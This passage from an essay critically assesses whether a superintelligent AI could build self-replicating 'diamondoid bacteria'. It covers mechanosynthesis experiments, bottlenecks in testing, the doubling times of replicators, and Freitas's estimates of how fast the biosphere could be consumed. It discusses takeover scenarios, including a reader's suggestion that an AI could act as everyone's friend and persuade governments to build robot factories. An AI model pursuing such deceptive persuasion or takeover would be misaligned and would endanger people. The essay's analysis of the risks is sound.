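A reader with a background in biochemistry at first doubted that diamond would be hard for enzymes to make, since they join carbon atoms all the time. After some discussion, the reader agreed that it would be very hard. One possible route was to strip an electron-rich group from the surface, leaving a positively charged carbon atom, and attach the next carbon there. Some enzymes do carry out strong oxidations, but the crystal would block more than half the space around the atom, leaving little room for the enzyme.

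Enzymes do sometimes attach a fourth carbon to a carbon atom. One enzyme that cells use to make cholesterol does this by folding a long, flexible molecule around a positively charged carbon atom inside a protected pocket. A diamond surface can't fold, so the same method wouldn't transfer easily. This leaves bhauth's case strong but unproven. Yudkowsky's plan to start from ribosomes might therefore require proteins to build several generations of other tools before any of them could work with diamond.

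### "Grey goo is unlikely"

bhauth had already made a broader case in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023). "Grey goo" is a nickname for tiny self-replicators that multiply until they have consumed everything. The post allows that genetic engineers could improve organisms and that AI could be dangerous in other ways. bhauth's target was the microscopic replicator that works on fundamentally different principles from life and outcompetes it.

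bhauth argues against the alternatives to biology one at a time. A replicator has to control many chemical reactions, and bhauth thinks this requires enzymes or something like them. These must bend to work, and parts that bend depend on weak interactions, so they can't survive great heat. Without liquid, the moving parts would stick together, and a vacuum inside the machine would leak whenever material came in. Water is the best liquid available. Making diamond requires a vacuum and chemicals that would destroy enzymes. A rigid arm wouldn't help much, because the floppy enzyme at its tip would shake too violently to place anything accurately. A machine with enzymes would also need ribosomes and amino acids, so its arms would be "a redundant side system to enzymatic life".

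Smalley had reached a similar conclusion about enzymes and water. Thomas Kwa, a LessWrong commenter who said he was no expert in chemistry, replied much as Drexler had. Kwa thought the machines in *Nanosystems* wouldn't need selective catalysts, because they would place atoms precisely. Covalent bonds would hold their parts in place and stop them clumping, and the book includes a pump for keeping gas out. bhauth had also asked how a machine with a diamond shell could reproduce if nothing can remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature. Kwa suggested that the parent could build a second, folded shell inside itself and unfold it before the two separated.

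bhauth denied that precise placement makes selective catalysts unnecessary and, in a later review of the post, stood by all of its arguments. Holding two molecules in the right position removes only part of the barrier to a reaction, bhauth wrote, and a catalyst often has to lower the energy of the halfway state too. Kwa pointed to computer simulations of rigid tools for placing carbon, which look nothing like enzymes. The post itself says such tools would need a high vacuum, so the disagreement comes back to whether a tiny machine could keep one while taking in raw materials.

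Another commenter pointed out that bhauth needed almost every step to hold, because one workable way around the obstacles would be enough to defeat the argument. That is a fair warning about any long proof of impossibility, but it doesn't supply a workable design. Several of the obstacles also come from the stickiness and heat motion of small parts, so a designer has to overcome them together.

Others asked how close cells are to the limits of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares say organisms are nowhere near the limits of energy efficiency. A commenter cited an estimate by the physicist Jeremy England that a dividing *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat that physics requires for growth at its speed and durability. By that estimate, a better replicator could save some energy but could not be hundreds of times more efficient. There is more room to improve on how plants use sunlight.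 A good solar panel turns over 20% of it into electricity, while most plants store about 1% or less as new growth. bhauth answered that the first stages of photosynthesis compare well with panels, and that a fair comparison would be with a machine that also captures carbon dioxide and makes chemicals from it. But bhauth's own post proposes a more efficient way for plants to fix carbon, which is the kind of improvement the lower-bound argument predicts.

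Algae copy themselves and diamond is strong, but Yudkowsky's argument requires one machine with both properties, and there is no known example. In trees, most of the cells that become wood stiffen their walls with lignin and then die, while a soft layer under the bark keeps dividing. Diatoms, single-celled algae with rigid glass shells, come closer. When one divides, each daughter takes half of the shell and grows a new half to fit inside it, but soft proteins in water still do all the copying. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine machines that are "to cells what airplanes are to birds". Aircraft do fly faster and carry more than birds, but they can't reproduce, so people have to build each one in a factory.

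## Whether a superintelligence could build them, and how fast

Even if physics allows a replicator much better than any cell, it is a near-term worry only if an AI could get from today's laboratories to a working machine within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could, because they see the design as mainly a matter of thinking and expect the testing to be short. Researchers have been attempting the first steps for more than twenty years, and their record gives some idea of how much testing the work needs.

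### The attempt to build with diamond

titotal went through that record in 2023. In the early 2000s Freitas and Ralph Merkle, an American computer scientist, started the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop mechanosynthesis with diamond. They planned to show that it worked, use it to build complicated structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

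All the publications titotal found from the project were theoretical. One described a tool made of diamond-like cages, with germanium atoms holding a pair of carbon atoms at the tip. The tool would press the pair onto a diamond surface, let it bond and pull away. In simulations the pair bonded easily, but it usually came off with the tool. The germanium version failed in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later simulation the germanium tool always succeeded, which titotal found hard to believe. The researchers also calculated that two such tools would fuse if their tips met, which would be a serious problem in a factory that used many of them.

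One experimental group joined the project, under Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had earlier criticised the whole idea. He told titotal that the group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. The microscope works by moving a very sharp tip over the sample, and the tip often goes blunt. On silicon, an experimenter can push the tip into the surface and it comes out with a usable silicon point. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The group changed to silicon and used the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond.

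Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with such a microscope. titotal guessed that, at the current pace, Drexler's factories were at least sixty years away, if they could work at all. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010 at the latest, but that forecast failed.

### Placing carbon on silicon

Freitas and Merkle carried on, and co-wrote three recent papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, that describe a way around the unreliable tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes swapping the usual roles of tip and sample. The researchers stood tall molecules on a flat surface and moved a blunt silicon probe with a clean, flat end over them. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The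 researchers know how the atoms in the molecule are arranged, because chemists made it, and after using one they move on to the next.

The molecule has three legs and a body based on adamantane, the smallest cage in the diamond structure, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Two more carbon atoms sit on top, under an iodine cap. The researchers remove the cap with a voltage, which leaves a reactive carbon atom. They then set the voltage to zero and bring the probe closer until something happens. In the first experiments, the molecule pulled a chosen hydrogen atom off the probe in 27 of 28 tries.

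Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to add carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to make a reactive spot, pressed the molecule against it and pulled away, leaving the two carbon atoms behind. This worked in 184 of 197 tries, or 93%. They made an X out of nine carbon pairs and lengthened other pairs into chains of four atoms. The different steps succeeded 84% to 97% of the time.

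Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same molecule left its carbon behind on bare silicon only about 54% of the time. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the legs. In all 163 tries, the new tool pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. A hundred of those tries were at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

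These results make part of what titotal and Moriarty said in 2023 out of date. Researchers can now use mechanical force to put carbon where they want it and then build on it. But they have done this on silicon, not diamond, and in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero.

The structures are also tiny. One of Drexler's gears has about 3,500 atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take 1,750 steps. To finish half its gears without a mistake, a machine could fail no more than about once in 2,500 steps. At best, the Ottawa team fails about once in 36 attempts to place carbon, although it has begun to correct some kinds of error. Speed is another problem. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that a basic self-contained assembler would need at least 70 million atoms. Building it would take more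 than two years at one atom a second, whereas Drexler's arm would place about a million atoms a second.

Work on proteins, where Yudkowsky's story starts, has moved faster. In 2025 a team led from Lausanne, Switzerland, published an AI method for designing proteins that stick to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target. The same year, David Baker's group at the University of Washington used AI to design enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond. Their shapes were unlike those of natural enzymes that do this, and the best were about as efficient as many natural enzymes, though on a test molecule that splits easily. These results make the first step of Yudkowsky's story more believable than it was in 2022. They add much less support for the later steps, because these proteins still work in water and none of them builds anything like diamond.

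### Thinking and testing

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments take time. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, not to eighteen minutes. In general, if thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

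1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. Suppose a project takes ten years, and nine of them go on thinking. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people would still need about a year, nearly all of it spent waiting for the laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a clever mind would also find ways to shorten the wait. It could get more out of old data, run many quick tests at once, or build something that works whichever of its guesses is right. It might ask a laboratory for one bacterium that makes every molecule it wants to try, instead of ordering the molecules separately. They point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because researchers improved their methods and equipment along the way. They also think careful people could have accepted Einstein's theory of general relativity before astronomers tested its prediction about the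 bending of starlight in 1919, because it had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

Neither example settles much. Someone had to build and test the better sequencing machines. Einstein could use decades of measurements of Mercury, but comparable measurements of carbon on silicon didn't exist until people did the experiments.

The Ottawa work is a small test of how far calculation can replace experiment. When the tool pulls away, the carbon stays behind if its bond to germanium breaks, and comes off with the tool if its bond to silicon breaks. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond was very slightly stronger, which suggests the carbon should come off. In the laboratory it stayed behind more than nine times in ten. A fuller simulation of the whole movement gave the right answer, so more computing can replace some experiments. But the team had laboratory results to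 check the simulation against, and an AI with only the two calculations would have had to decide which to trust.

titotal expected experiments to be the main bottleneck. Good simulations of molecules can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and are still approximate. An AI that relied on human laboratory staff would have to work at their pace, and an automated laboratory might take years to build. A commenter who debated this with titotal thought it might take less than a year if a whole country helped. The commenter guessed that a million superintelligences had about an even chance of making some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5% chance of making one from diamondoid. titotal was more than 95% confident that some replicator more impressive than bacteria is possible, but didn't think they could invent it in a year with the resources on Earth. Their main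 disagreement was about speed.

Current AI is uneven in this respect. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a computer can check a formal proof without any experiment. Drugs that AI helped to discover still need years of trials. Those trials are an extreme case, since diseases take time to develop and regulators have to protect patients, while experiments that press a molecule against silicon don't involve patients. Nanotechnology probably falls somewhere between mathematics and drug development, so it could take anywhere from months to decades.

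Hardly anyone has tried to narrow the range. The research group Epoch AI complained in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular inventions would be. It proposed choosing one technology, making some assumptions about the AIs, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. It could name only one public example, a study of solar power.

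### How fast a replicator could multiply

A replicator one micron across would weigh about 10⁻¹⁵ kg. A tonne is 10¹⁸ times as much, so one replicator would have to go through about 60 doublings to become a tonne of them. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give an hour as a conservative doubling time for Drexler's kind of machine, so this would take about 60 hours. At ten hours per doubling, as in some algae, it would take 25 days.

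Sunlight would soon limit growth. Averaged over day and night, a square metre of ground receives roughly 200 watts, and a kilogram of dry biomass stores about 20 megajoules. A square metre would therefore take about 116 days to produce a kilogram at 1% efficiency, or about six days at 20%.

This doesn't rule out hourly doubling at the start. A single layer of micron-sized machines weighs about a gram per square metre, and sunlight could supply the energy to double it in under three hours at 1% efficiency, or about eight minutes at 20%. But a tonne of them would cover a square kilometre. Once the machines had covered all the ground they could reach, new ones would only shade the old, and the total would grow by a steady amount each day instead of doubling.

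Freitas estimated that replicators that consume living things would take about 20 months to convert the whole biosphere if they warmed the Earth by only 4°C. Heat was the main limit, because he assumed that building each kilogram would release 100 megajoules. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to detect. He calculated that replicators living on air and sunlight could block out the sun in about two days, not counting the time they would need to spread, which he put at 30 days if they drifted on the wind from a single place. He thought good monitoring could catch every case early, but the airborne replicators would take only three and a half hours to go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking all of it.

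Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas for machines that would both darken the sky and consume all living things in under three days, but his two-day estimate covered only the darkness. In a footnote, they argue that he wrongly assumed a single radiation strike would disable a machine, and so gave his machines thick shields that made them too heavy. They suggest that the fastest possible time to consume the biosphere, starting from one replicator, might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

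Three hours is hard to believe, even with thinner shields. Machines from a single starting point would have to travel at about 1,850 metres a second, more than five times the speed of sound, to reach the far side of the Earth in time. By Freitas's figures, a last doubling that took less than about twelve days would also heat the ground to the boiling point of water, unless the machines wasted far less energy than he assumed.

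### Slower ways to replace human industry

Yudkowsky and Soares say their case doesn't depend on any of this. They deliberately wrote the takeover story in their book without giving the AI a general ability to build with atomic precision. Tiny molecular machines do appear in Chapter 9, where the story ends. They explain in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* (If Anyone Builds It) that the chapter is their best guess at technology close to the limits of physics. They expect a superintelligence to have an overwhelming technological advantage, but think it would win without one.

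The AI would still need a way to replace the people who keep it running. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky said he expected a superintelligence could rebuild an economy with existing robots, though he denied that a moderately smart AI could. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post on the same forum, proposes living things that carry plans for large machines in their DNA and, if those prove impossible, self-copying robot factories. It cites an estimate that such factories could double in about five weeks. One commenter suggested engineered animals that an AI would steer remotely, since some animal populations double in one to three days.

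Another commenter objected that real fruit flies can't do anything an AI would need. Epoch AI also called biological growth rates weak evidence, though the solar power study it cited found that robots could double a simple power system in weeks. Existing industry is much slower. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to double that stock even if they made nothing else. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that a machine shop would need around five years to copy itself, and it still couldn't make its own electronics.

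Small differences in doubling time become large ones over the twenty doublings that it takes to grow a millionfold:

| Replicator | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's machines, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe them | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| Engineered animals | 1 to 3 days | 3 to 9 weeks |
| Robot factories | 5 weeks | 2 years |
| Today's factories making only factories | 2 years | 40 years |

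People would have far more time to notice the slower kinds and respond. One reader of the post argued that an AI could not build mines, factories and ships in secret, and that if it had to build them, people might get two or three chances to correct their mistakes instead of one. The same reader expected such an AI to act like everyone's best friend and persuade investors and governments that robot factories were a wonderful idea. People would then see the factories being built but might welcome them.

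### Whether the example costs credibility

If the argument can do without diamondoid bacteria, the main reason to mention them is to persuade people, but many critics think they make the argument less convincing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger from AI seriously, listed them among the things that made the subject feel unreal to him. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, called the idea "patently ridiculous". titotal thought that anyone who looked for the phrase in scientific papers would find nothing and conclude that Yudkowsky had made it up.

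titotal thought Yudkowsky's change to "covalently bonded" made this worse, because the phrase fits every ordinary bacterium and readers could no longer look up what he meant. titotal much preferred a commenter's suggestion, "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", because it at least accurately described what Yudkowsky believed.

Others advised Yudkowsky to talk about engineered diseases and ordinary robots. He worried that people would then picture a film in which the heroes beat the disease and find the AI's hiding place. He wanted them to understand that the real thing would be worse than his example. After the book came out, a commenter on the LessWrong post who had followed Freitas and Merkle's work since the 1990s said that the book's move away from exotic nanotechnology was among the things they appreciated most about it.
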